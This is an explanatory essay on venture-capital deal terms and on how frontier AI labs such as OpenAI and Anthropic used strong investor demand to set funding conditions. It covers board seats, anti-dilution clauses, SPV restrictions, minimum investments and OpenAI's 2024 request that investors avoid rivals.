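# Frontier AI labs' leverage over their investors

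## How do investors normally gain influence over a private company?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For most of their history, both have spent more than customers paid them and covered much of the gap by selling new shares to outside investors. A private company, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, sells new shares in batches called funding rounds. Investors can refuse to pay until the company accepts their conditions, so they usually get some say over the company as well as a share of its value.

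In October 2024, press reports said that OpenAI had asked investors who wanted to join its funding round not to fund certain rival companies. OpenAI could set conditions for its investors because it had leverage. In bargaining, as opposed to borrowing, leverage is the ability to get one's terms because the other side would lose more if the deal fell through. With most young companies, the investors have more leverage, and in an ordinary deal they use it to gain lasting influence over the company.

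### From term sheet to closing

Suppose a young software company needs $20 million and a venture capital fund is considering investing. Venture capital funds are partnerships that invest money from pension funds, endowments and similar institutions in young private companies. According to *Engineering a Venture Capital Market* (Gilson, 2002), a fund usually lasts about ten years and its managers commonly keep a fifth of the profit. The managers therefore care about the price the fund pays and about exiting before the fund ends, either by selling the company or by listing its shares.

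Once the fund decides to invest, it gives the company a term sheet, a short document listing its conditions. The two sides then bargain for a few days to a year, according to Chicago Booth's *Bargaining Power*. American deals commonly start from a set of free templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of US venture investors. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes them as the industry benchmark.

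NVCA's *Term Sheet for Series A Preferred Stock Financing* (2020) is the template for a company's first large venture round. By signing it, the company promises to keep the terms confidential and not to look for other offers for an agreed number of days, but the fund does not promise to invest. Delaware courts have sometimes enforced a duty to negotiate in good faith on the basis of a "non-binding" term sheet, so it still gives the company a little protection. The fund then examines the company's books and legal affairs, lawyers draft the full contracts, and the company files a new charter that creates the new shares. At the closing, the fund pays and receives its shares.

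Say the company has 8 million shares, and the two sides value it at $80 million before the investment, or $10 a share. The fund pays $20 million for 2 million new shares and now owns a fifth of a company worth $100 million on paper. Its shares are normally convertible preferred stock, which the holder can exchange for ordinary (common) shares but which has first claim on the proceeds if the company is sold or liquidated. If a buyer later pays only $50 million for the company, the fund would get $10 million if it held common shares. Under the simplest version of the NVCA terms, its preferred shares entitle it to its original $20 million first, and the common shareholders divide the remaining $30 million.

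### What the fund gets besides shares

The preferred shares vote alongside the common shares, so the fund has 20% of the votes. That is rarely enough to win a vote, but the contracts also give the fund other rights.

An investor's most valuable source of influence is probably a seat on the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, approves large spending and decides whether to sell the company or issue more shares. In the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) template, one director represents the lead investor, who negotiates the funding round, one represents the other investors and one represents the common shareholders. The chief executive also has a seat, and at least one more goes to an outsider acceptable to the other directors. Some investors get only an observer seat, which lets them attend meetings but not vote.

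Protective provisions list actions the company may not take without the consent of an agreed share of the preferred stockholders. The NVCA list includes selling or dissolving the company, issuing new shares that rank equal to or above the fund's, borrowing beyond a set limit, and changing the size of the board. Under an optional second list, the company needs the vote of a director elected by the preferred stockholders to hire or fire senior executives, enter a new line of business, or sell or license important technology outside the ordinary course of business.

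These vetoes can block a decision but cannot start one (Ewens and Malenko, 2025, *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*), so they are of limited help to an investor who wants to change what a company does. A fund with vetoes alone can stop a sale, but it cannot force one or replace the chief executive. Earlier research cited in the paper found that in startup sales where venture investors lacked control of the board, common shareholders were more likely to receive something before the investors had recovered their full liquidation preference. The investors were apparently paying for the other directors' cooperation.

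The fund also gets information rights, which are contractual rights to see the company's confidential accounts and plans. Under the NVCA terms, the fund receives annual and quarterly accounts and a budget thirty days before the financial year ends, and it has access to staff and premises. Only investors above a chosen size qualify, and competitors are excluded. The term sheet leaves open whether a fund that owns part of a competitor counts as a competitor.

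Finally, the fund may have a pro rata right, which lets it join later rounds in proportion to its stake. If the company next sells 2.5 million new shares and the fund buys none, its stake falls from 20% to 16%. The pro rata right lets it buy 500,000 of them and stay at 20%. *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms and found them relatively unwilling to give up pro rata rights or board control in negotiations, and much more willing to compromise on dividends.

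*Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 companies, nearly all from the late 1980s and the 1990s. Investors together held a majority of board seats in 25% of cases and founders in 14%. In the remaining 61% neither side did, and outsiders whom both had accepted could cast the deciding votes. Investors more often held a majority of shareholder votes, in 53% of financings even if the founders met every target and in 69% if the founders missed their targets or left early. The contracts came from 14 venture firms that Kaplan and Stromberg already knew, and the median round was $4.5 million, so the percentages are a poor guide to companies that raise billions. However, the contracts contain the same kinds of rights as the NVCA templates.

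Ewens and Malenko followed the boards of 7,780 American startups between 2002 and 2017 and found that control usually shifts toward investors as a company raises more money. At the first financing, the most common arrangement was control by founders and executives (47% of firms). By the fourth, investors controlled the board in 62% of firms. But the pattern weakened over time. Investors controlled the board after the second round in 60% of startups that first raised venture money in 2003, compared with about 25% of those that first raised it in 2013.

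Ewens and Malenko connect the fall in investor control of boards to a growing supply of private capital, which gave founders more choice. Their stronger evidence comes from 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet and some kinds of startup no longer had to buy expensive hardware before they could begin. In the industries where this helped most, investor control of boards became less likely relative to other industries. This evidence suggests that board control is part of what founders give investors in exchange for money, and that they give up less of it when they need less money or can get it elsewhere.

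### Why the next round matters so much

Venture funds usually provide money in stages. A fund pays for the next step, perhaps a working prototype, then decides whether to pay for the one after that. Gilson treats this staged funding as a form of control in its own right. The fund can decline to continue even if the company has met its targets. A company that will run out of cash in eighteen months therefore has to keep its investors willing to fund it, whatever rights its charter gives them.

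Gilson gives several reasons why the company would find it hard to raise money elsewhere. Outsiders will suspect that the existing investors, who know the company best, are unhappy with it. The existing investors also typically have a right of first refusal on new shares, so an outsider who spends months studying the company may lose a good deal to them. The outsider gets the shares only when these better-informed investors have turned them down. This is a version of the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize.

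Backers can punish a company without abandoning it, by offering a lower price. Suppose the software company disappoints and has to sell its 2.5 million new shares at $6 instead of $10. Most venture contracts then compensate the earlier investor through an anti-dilution clause, which lowers the price at which its preferred shares convert into common ones. The usual formula is

new conversion price = old conversion price × (A + B) / (A + C)

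where A is the number of shares before the new sale (10 million), B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price ($15 million at $10, or 1.5 million) and C is the number the company actually sells (2.5 million). The result is $10 × 11.5 / 12.5, or $9.20. The fund's 2 million preferred shares now convert into about 2.17 million common shares, and it has paid nothing for the difference. The founders' share of the company shrinks accordingly. Kaplan and Stromberg found some clause of this type in almost 95% of financings.

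Investors sometimes also stage the money within a single round. They promise a total, pay part of it at closing and release the rest in tranches, often only if the company meets a condition. Unlike in a new round, the two sides have already agreed on the price and terms of each tranche. In the Kaplan and Stromberg contracts, investors held money back this way in almost 15% of financings, and in two of them they paid only 5% at the start. The practice is common enough that NVCA (2025) added standard wording for tranches to its model documents.

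Investors seem to stage their funding most heavily when a company is hard for outsiders to judge. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed firms and found that investors monitored more often in industries that spent heavily on research and owned few physical assets. From that pattern, one would expect investors to fund an AI developer in short stages and monitor it closely.

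Staging also gives investors room for abuse. A fund could offer an unfairly low price to a company that has done everything it promised, knowing that outsiders will hesitate to invest if it refuses to. Gilson argues that reputation restrains fund managers, because they will need to attract other founders later, and founders and investors quickly hear about bad treatment. That restraint works only for investors who expect to do many more deals. The leverage from staging also depends on outsiders reading a backer's refusal as bad news. If a dozen large investors have already studied a company and want to buy, they will probably learn little from one refusal, and the threat to withhold money is much weaker.

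### Influence without a contract

Investors can go to court to enforce formal rights such as board seats, vetoes and information rights, but much of their influence is informal. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 87% of venture firms reported giving the companies they back strategic guidance, 72% reported connecting them with other investors, and 69% with customers. Slightly under half reported helping to hire employees. These figures are self-reported, and founders might give lower ones. Still, a founder who relies on an investor for introductions has a reason to listen to that investor.

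A well-known backer also gives a young company credibility with customers, suppliers and potential employees, who may be unable to judge the technology but can see that an experienced fund has invested. Gilson notes that this help becomes less valuable as the company builds its own record. A lab with a famous product, for example, does not need a venture fund to introduce it to customers. Investors' informal influence therefore tends to fade as the company succeeds, even if their formal rights remain.

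### When investors offer too much money

Now suppose investors offer the software company $60 million but it wants only $20 million, so the round is oversubscribed. The amount the company lets each investor buy is that investor's allocation. Under the NVCA template, both the company and the lead investor must agree to any additional investors. Existing holders with pro rata rights also have a claim on part of the round. The company can offer the rest to whomever it likes, and an investor with no other way to invest may accept its terms.

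Investors who cannot get an allocation of their own sometimes buy through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), an entity that pools several people's money for one investment. The SPV is the shareholder and its members own stakes in the SPV, so they normally have no vote or information rights in the company itself.

Frontier labs also raise money from strategic investors, which do business with the companies they invest in, for example by selling them chips or cloud computing. Microsoft is a strategic investor in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google are in Anthropic. A strategic investor may care as much about selling to the lab as about the value of its stake.

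Both labs are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped investors' profits. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a PBC. According to OpenAI, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, then held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. The foundation appoints the directors.

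Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic as a PBC in 2021. It has sold some of its largest backers shares that carry no general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of its board. Investors who keep funding an ordinary startup can expect to end up controlling its board, but at OpenAI and Anthropic they cannot gain control this way.

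## Why can a frontier lab choose its investors and set their terms?

Investors bought into OpenAI and Anthropic despite terms that deny them control, which would normally put them off. In several rounds between 2024 and mid-2026, they reportedly offered both labs more money than the labs were willing to take. A surplus of offers strengthens a lab's position because it changes what each side would lose without a deal.

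### What each side would do without a deal

In a negotiation, each side compares the offer with the best thing it could do if the talks failed. A lab that turns an investor away might sell the same shares to someone else, borrow, rely on its cash and revenue, or spend less. The investor might back another lab, buy shares in listed technology companies, or wait for something better. The side with the better alternative can refuse more offers, so it usually gets more of what it wants.

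In an oversubscribed round, a lab can replace any one investor with the next in the queue, who would pay the same price per share. It therefore makes sense for the lab to concede, at most, the value an investor adds beyond what the next one would bring. That value could be large if the investor also brings customers or computing power, but it is close to nothing for a fund that brings only money.

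Investors have few labs to choose from because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. For a fund that expects one of them to win the market, shares in another are a poor substitute. In 2024, OpenAI made that alternative even less attractive by asking its backers not to fund certain rivals. A source quoted by the Financial Times linked the request to the size of investor demand, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*.

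### An invented example

Suppose a lab wants to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $190 billion before the new money, so the new investors will together own 5% of a $200 billion company. The lab has $25 billion of offers. One investor offers $1 billion, which would buy 0.5% of the company, and asks for a board seat.

If the lab refuses and the investor leaves, $24 billion of offers remain, so the lab still raises $10 billion at the same price and keeps the seat. Suppose the investor expects the stake to double in value over five years, while its next-best investment would grow by 40%. Leaving would cost the investor $600 million in expected profit, so it will take the shares without the seat unless the seat is worth more than that.

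Now suppose the offers total only $8 billion. The lab is $2 billion short if it accepts them all, and $3 billion short without this investor. It might have to postpone a data centre or train a smaller model, and it has to weigh that against giving up a board seat. The investor's request hasn't changed, but refusing it now costs the lab $1 billion. The other investors are in the same position and may start asking for concessions too.

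The lab could still try cutting its price. At a starting valuation of $150 billion, the $10 billion would buy 6.25% of the company instead of 5%, and the better deal might attract new investors. If they put in another $3 billion, the lab could again do without the investor who wants a seat. Existing shareholders would give up an extra 1.25% of the company. That loss roughly limits what the investor can get, because the lab would rather cut its price than concede anything worse.

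More generally, a lab that wants an amount T and has total offers of D can do without an investor offering d as long as

D − d ≥ T

With $25 billion of offers and a $10 billion target, a single investor could keep the lab from reaching its target only by withdrawing an offer of more than $15 billion. Sixteen funds offering $1 billion each could do so together if they all insisted on the same condition, but each would be tempted to drop the condition and buy the shares the others had refused. The lab could make this more likely by setting a deadline.

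### Why investors give up rights as well as paying more

Investors in a funding round usually pay the same price per share, so a fund that is afraid of missing out can't easily offer more than the others. Forge, a platform for trading private companies' shares, lists one price on its *Anthropic stock* page, $589.01, for the $41.29 billion of shares that it records as Anthropic's Series H-1 in May 2026. A fund can instead stand out by doing without a board seat, accepting limits on reselling its shares, or deciding quickly with less information.

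Many of these rights are also worth little to a small shareholder. A fund that invests $2 billion in a lab valued at $900 billion gets about 0.2% of the company, which will almost never decide a shareholder vote. The founders, however, may care a lot about keeping control. If a right is worth, say, $10 million to the fund and $200 million to the founders, both sides do better when the fund gives it up in exchange for a larger allocation. The fund is still taking a risk, because protective rights matter most when a company gets into trouble.

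Venture funds have a particular reason to fear missing a winner. The most a fund can lose on an investment is the money it put in, but a very successful company can return many times that, and a few such companies often produce most of a fund's profit. In 2024 the Californian venture firm Menlo Ventures led a $750 million round in Anthropic at a valuation of $18.4 billion. It was the largest investment Menlo had ever made, according to The Next Web (2026), and its managing partner Shawn Carolan has called it a "bet-the-firm moment". By May 2026 Anthropic's valuation was about 52 times as high, though each of Menlo's shares had gained less because Anthropic had issued new ones. A manager who had turned that deal down over a missing veto would have had to justify the decision to the pension funds and endowments whose money they managed.

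### Does research on venture contracts support this?

In ordinary venture deals, the investors are the harder side to replace. *Venture Capital Contracts* (Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, 2021) uses a large set of startups' first funding rounds to estimate how contract terms affect a company's chance of success and how the two sides split its value. Better startups tend to attract better investors, which makes it hard to tell whether a startup succeeded because of its contract or because it was good to begin with. To separate these effects, the paper models how founders and investors search for each other and decide whom to accept. It finds that venture capitalists use their bargaining power to get more than they would under the division of shares that maximises the startup's chance of success.

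A draft of *Venture Capital Contracts* (2018) gives two reasons why venture capitalists have bargaining power over founders. An investor with less experience and a weaker network is usually a poor substitute for a better one, and venture capitalists negotiate many more of these contracts than founders do. Both reasons apply much less to a frontier lab's funding round. The lab has no close substitutes, while its investors mostly offer the same thing, and it employs finance staff and lawyers who have been through many rounds. The study did not cover such deals, so this is an inference from its reasoning.

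When Ewens and colleagues simulated a market in which founders and investors could find each other more easily, bargaining power shifted toward the investors. Easier searching gives founders more investors to compare, but it also makes it easier for investors to move on to another promising startup, and in this market the investors' gain apparently mattered more. That gain would probably matter less to an investor who wants shares in OpenAI, because searching won't turn up an equivalent company.

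*Venture Capital Contract Design* (Williams, 2017) tested more directly whether plentiful money changes the terms. It examined more than 5,500 American venture financings from 2004 to 2015 and used the total supply of venture capital as a measure of founders' bargaining power. The supply was related to both the price of the deals and their other terms. This suggests that founders also get different rights when money is plentiful, although other economic conditions change along with the supply of capital and may explain part of the pattern. The link to other terms is important because some economists would expect bargaining power to affect only the price. In their view, the two sides should agree on whatever rights make the company most valuable, then haggle over how to divide that value.

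There are too few frontier labs for this kind of statistical study, and most of their contracts are confidential. The evidence consists of individual episodes, many known only from press reports that cite unnamed people.

### Anthropic's refusal of pooled money

Anthropic treated Menlo differently as demand grew. In the 2024 round, Menlo put in about $500 million through an SPV and added $250 million from its own fund and people at the firm, The Next Web reports. The SPV let Menlo bring in far more money than it could comfortably commit itself. Menlo wanted to increase its stake before a larger round it expected later in the year, according to OODA Loop.

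*Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* (Albergotti, 2024) notes that startups usually prefer direct investment because it is simpler. Its unnamed sources said Anthropic accepted the SPV partly because Menlo had brought it many new customers. Another fund might not have offered that. The SPV also supplied about two thirds of the round, which would have been a lot of money to replace.

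SPVs were common at the time. The Information reported that Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm and one of OpenAI's main backers, set up a small one when it led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares. At least two smaller firms used SPVs to buy shares in the same sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

By the summer of 2025, Anthropic was telling investors that it no longer wanted SPV money in its next round, and it told Menlo specifically to invest its own capital, according to a Business Insider report based on two people familiar with the matter and summarised in Telecomlive's *OpenAI-rival Anthropic sets limits on how investors can participate*. Anthropic was then raising about $5 billion at a valuation of $170 billion.

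Anthropic could now do without the money. It had first set out to raise $3 billion and increased the target because so many investors were interested, Muppidi reported in The Information, citing a person who had spoken to company executives. In August, Bloomberg's sources said the target had doubled from $5 billion to $10 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Anthropic may also have introduced the new rule because it had become more concerned to know who its shareholders were. But it would have found the rule much harder to impose on an investor supplying most of its round.

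In 2026, Anthropic still barred SPVs from acquiring its stock and prohibited offers to invest in its past or future rounds through them, according to its notice *Unauthorized Anthropic stock sales and investment scams* (2026), first published on February 11. The next day, it announced that it had raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in a round led by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026).

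The notice also covers people who already own shares. Under Anthropic's bylaws, any sale that its board has not approved is void, and the buyer does not become a shareholder. In May 2026 Anthropic added a list of eight firms it said were not authorised to trade its stock, including the well-known platforms Hiive and Forge. In the version Quartz (2026) described, Anthropic warned that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either committing fraud or offering something that might be worthless. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) reported that worried buyers filled investor chat groups and days later still did not know whether their holdings were valid.

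Hiive and Forge told Axios (*Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*, 2026) that they only handle transfers the company has approved. Forge also asked Anthropic to remove it from the list in its notice, which Anthropic later did. In a later version of the notice, Anthropic names only one firm, Unicorns Exchange, and no longer suggests that sellers are likely committing fraud, but it adds that removing a firm does not mean approving its investments.

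Axios found that many SPVs still claimed to hold Anthropic shares, and that some had filed papers with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, Garfinkle (2026) described it as common knowledge that SPVs were among Anthropic's shareholders. Some of these SPVs may have dated from the Menlo deal or others that Anthropic had accepted, so their existence does not prove that investors broke the ban.

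A lab can keep an SPV out of a new round because no new share exists until the lab issues it. Policing shares it has already issued is much harder. A shareholder can keep the shares in its own name and promise to pass on their value under a private contract that the company may never hear about. Under Delaware law, a restriction adopted after a shareholder bought its shares also applies to them only if the shareholder agrees. Axios expected little enforcement because lawsuits could have delayed Anthropic's planned stock market listing. It also pointed out that most startups require their board to approve transfers of common stock. Anthropic's transfer rules alone are therefore weak evidence of unusual leverage. The instruction to Menlo is better evidence, because Anthropic was turning down money from one of its largest backers.

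### Minimum investments and short deadlines

Labs have also reportedly set a minimum size for each investment. In OpenAI's 2024 round the minimum was $250 million, according to unnamed sources cited by The Decoder. The investments that became public fit this figure. Tiger Global put in $350 million and Altimeter at least $250 million, according to unnamed sources cited by the Los Angeles Times (2024). OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, so the round had room for at most 26 investors at that minimum. A company struggling to fill a round would probably not turn away a fund offering $100 million.

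Even in that round, the lead investor, Thrive Capital, got special treatment. It received an option to invest another $1 billion at a $150 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI closes record $6.6B funding round at $157B valuation* (2024). If OpenAI's valuation later reached $300 billion, Thrive could pay $1 billion for shares worth about $2 billion. Lead investors commonly commit first, before the company knows how much demand there will be, and their decision gives other investors confidence. The company may therefore find an investor much harder to replace at the start of a round than at the end.

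A lab may not need a product to set a minimum investment. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, asked investors in her new company, Thinking Machines Lab, for at least $50 million each, according to two sources in a Business Insider story excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Mira Murati Is Asking Investors To Commit*. The company closed the round in July 2025 with $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. Fortune (2025) called it the largest seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares) ever.

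Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of more than $30 billion without a product either, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati raises $2 billion for six-month-old AI startup*. Elon Musk's xAI raised $6 billion at a $24 billion valuation in May 2024, according to Shibu's *OpenAI Has the Biggest Funding Round Ever and Crosses 250 Million Users*. No similar minimums or deadlines seem to have become public for either company, so their valuations are evidence of strong demand but reveal little about what else they asked of investors.

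Leverage that depends on a few famous researchers can disappear quickly. In January 2026, while Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, Murati announced that she had fired a co-founder, Barret Zoph. Several researchers also left. The departures unsettled investors and put the planned round in doubt, The Decoder reported, drawing on Woo and Palazzolo's story in The Information, *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*.

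Anthropic set the best-documented deadline in late April 2026, when it gave interested investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers, according to Garfinkle. Ordinary negotiations over a term sheet can last for months. Clara Vydyanath, who had worked for years in the market for private companies' shares, told Garfinkle that she had never seen a company openly invite bids like this. An investor with two days to answer mostly has to decide whether to invest and how much, with little time to study the company, bargain over individual rights or find out whether other investors object to the same terms.

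Anthropic was also willing to wait. In mid-April it had so far resisted several offers that valued it at about $800 billion or more, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). Two weeks later it was considering offers above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had put off the round until Anthropic had settled several deals for computing capacity, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder. A company about to run out of cash could not have waited, and waiting seems to have brought Anthropic a better price.

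### Why a lab might want a lower price

A lab can choose its investors if it sets its share price low enough that they want more shares than it is selling. It can then pick the investors it prefers or ask them for something besides money. If it instead raised the price until just enough investors remained, it would get the most money for each share but would have to accept all of them.

Earlier investors in Anthropic had negotiated terms that would give them extra shares if its valuation passed certain thresholds, so a higher price in its 2024 round could have reduced the percentage owned by everyone else. People familiar with the deal told Albergotti that this was part of why Anthropic aimed for a lower valuation than it might have had and chose an existing backer to lead the round instead of opening it widely to new ones. It sought a valuation of $15 billion to $20 billion, up from about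 $5 billion.

Those earlier investors had evidently negotiated when Anthropic needed them more, and their terms still constrained it after it became popular. Some people in Silicon Valley took the modest price as a sign that Anthropic was having trouble raising money. Albergotti's sources, who were familiar with the deal, disagreed, though some may have had an interest in doing so. A low valuation can mean either that demand is weak or that a lab has chosen a lower price than investors would have paid.

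### What does a claim of oversubscription prove?

A lab gains from telling investors that its round is oversubscribed, because investors who believe it will ask for less. The claim has this effect even if it is false, at least until enough investors walk away to test it. Brokers and existing shareholders also benefit from the claim, so when it comes from the seller's side, the first question is what investors actually offered.

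Investors can often withdraw their early offers, and those who expect the lab to cut their allocation have a reason to ask for more than they want. Suppose ten funds each want $100 million of a $1 billion round, and each expects to receive a fifth of what it requests. Each will ask for $500 million. The lab can truthfully say that the round is five times oversubscribed, although the funds together want only the $1 billion it is selling.

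Estimates of demand for Anthropic shares in 2026 are uncertain. One anonymous market insider told Garfinkle that he had counted $200 billion of demand at ten money managers and thought the total might reach $1 trillion. Some of that may well be double-counted, since the same buyer could have approached several managers, and Garfinkle cautions that the demand could be overstated because nobody tracks this market. But the insider had also seen SPVs stacked more than four layers deep, with a one-time fee of 20%, annual fees of 2% and more than 30% of any profit going to the managers. Buyers who accept such fees must want the shares badly, even if some do not understand what they are paying.

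A lab's actions are better evidence of investor demand than its claims, especially actions that would hurt the lab if demand were weak. In August 2025 OpenAI raised $8.3 billion in a round that was five times oversubscribed, according to the New York Times. *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI made room for new investors by giving smaller allocations to many early backers, who were reportedly frustrated. OpenAI probably would not have annoyed the people most likely to fund it again if it had expected trouble raising more money.

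If the reported multiple was right, OpenAI had about $41 billion of offers. The largest known participant, the investment firm Dragoneer, put in $2.8 billion, a third of the money raised. OpenAI could have refused it and still had more than $38 billion to choose from. Even if only a fifth of that amount had been real demand, it would have nearly filled the round.

The amount a company finally raises is even firmer evidence of demand, because investors have signed for it. Figures reported before a deal can change a lot. In early May 2026, the Financial Times put Anthropic's planned round at up to $50 billion. Shortly afterwards, Bloomberg's sources said at least $30 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic in talks to raise $30bn at a $900bn valuation*. On May 28, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (*Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*,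 2026). Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of that, so investors wanted at least $50 billion of new shares at that price. The announcement does not include how many others Anthropic turned away.

### Investors that a lab cannot easily replace

Most of the investors in these examples were small compared with the rounds they joined. But frontier labs have needed more capital than any private companies before them, and very few investors can provide the largest sums. OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 was the largest venture round on record at the time. Six months later, OpenAI arranged a $40 billion round, mostly with the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Fortune (2025), citing the research firm PitchBook, described that round as the largest financing of all time. A year later, OpenAI raised $122 billion, about three times its previous record, according to Bloomberg's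 *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

| Date | Lab | Amount | Valuation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic | $750 million | $18.4 billion | The Next Web |
| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $24 billion | Shibu |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | SiliconANGLE |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | Fortune |
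| July 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | $12 billion | Fortune |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | Axios |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Anthropic |

Some of these totals include money that investors had promised but not yet paid. OpenAI's $8.3 billion in August 2025 was part of the $40 billion round.

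A very large investor can be indispensable even if a round is oversubscribed. Suppose a lab wants $120 billion and has offers of $150 billion, including $50 billion from one investor. Without that investor, the lab would be $20 billion short. It can turn away any of the small funds, but it has to take the large investor's terms seriously.

OpenAI's 2026 round was closer to this second example. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and SoftBank and the chip designer Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion each. Together they accounted for $110 billion of the $122 billion round. OpenAI would have needed 200 funds investing $250 million each, its reported minimum in 2024, to replace Amazon. Amazon also got a condition that a small investor could hardly have asked for. According to Bloomberg, it will pay $35 billion of the $50 billion only if OpenAI lists its shares or reaches a technological milestone.

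Amazon and Nvidia are strategic investors, so OpenAI would risk losing more than their money if it fell out with them. They would also lose potential sales, because a lab that raises $122 billion will spend much of it on chips and data centres, which they want to supply. When neither side can easily replace the other, demand from smaller investors does not determine who gets the better terms.

Anthropic's round in May 2026 was less concentrated. Bloomberg's sources expected each of the four lead investors to put in about $2 billion, according to Chowdhry's *Anthropic Reportedly Raising Over $30 Billion At $900+ Billion Valuation*. If they did, each supplied about 4% of the new money, and Anthropic could probably have replaced any of them within days. Its strategic partners are larger investors, but they are also the main holders of its non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1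 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to list on the stock market.

That filing shows that Anthropic is under little immediate pressure to raise money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. But it also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If revenue keeps growing fast, customers will pay for most of that. If growth disappoints, Anthropic would need a very large amount of outside funding just as investors were becoming more doubtful about it.

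## What did OpenAI ask of its investors in 2024, and did it work?

In October 2024, OpenAI sold $6.6 billion of new shares at a valuation of $157 billion. During the negotiations, it asked investors not to fund certain competitors, which is an exclusivity request whether or not it is legally binding.

According to all the public evidence, OpenAI discouraged at least some investors from backing rivals. That evidence consists of press reports citing unnamed sources, court papers that include a sworn statement by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, and some private messages that came out in a lawsuit. The accounts differ on how hard OpenAI pushed and what an investor would lose by ignoring it.

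### What the press reported

*OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (Slashdot, 2024) quotes a Financial Times report of 2 October 2024, in which three people with knowledge of the talks said OpenAI had made clear that it "expected an exclusive funding arrangement". The newspaper named Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI among the companies OpenAI wanted investors to avoid. Venture capitalists told it that companies rarely insist on exclusivity.

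The Reuters report *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (Hu, Tong and Cai, 2024) had the longest list, naming Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean. The first three compete with OpenAI to build large language models. Perplexity runs an AI search engine, and Glean sells software for searching a company's own documents. Hu and colleagues took the inclusion of these two as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more tools of its own. At the time, OpenAI expected its revenue to grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $11.6 billion in 2025.

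Hu and colleagues reported that the request was not legally binding and did not cover investments that past investors had already made. They also noted that venture firms generally avoid backing direct competitors of companies in their portfolios, to protect their reputations. But they found it unusual that OpenAI had drawn up a list of competitors.

The Information named four of the five companies, leaving out Glean, and cited two people with direct knowledge of the request. One of them said investors were not contractually required to comply and would not be punished for funding a competitor later. An investor who had put a significant sum into the round said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival.

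These reports are compatible, because a company can make its expectations very clear in a negotiation without writing them into a contract. The Financial Times passage describes the negotiation, while the other two outlets also covered the investors' legal position. None of the three accounts mentions a signed promise of exclusivity.

An unenforceable request can still influence investors who expect to need the company's goodwill. OpenAI decides who gets an allocation in its next round, and it doesn't have to explain its choices. Suppose a fund expects to make $100 million from that allocation and thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI would leave it out for backing a rival. The expected cost of backing the rival is then $20 million, even though the fund has signed nothing. A fund that doesn't plan to buy more OpenAI shares has much less to fear. None of the three outlets reported that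 OpenAI had punished an investor this way.

### The "soft promise" of 2022

OpenAI's leaders had discussed such a request two years earlier. Alex Heath's column for The Verge, *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (2026), reproduces October 2022 messages that became public as evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Altman wrote to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, its president, about Reid Hoffman. Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, had co-founded a competing lab, Inflection, while he sat on OpenAI's board.

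Sutskever wrote that he felt betrayed. Altman was more forgiving. He recalled that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when nobody else would and had helped secure its first deal with Microsoft, though he thought Hoffman had been careless about Inflection. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, something "only a select few companies ever get to do".

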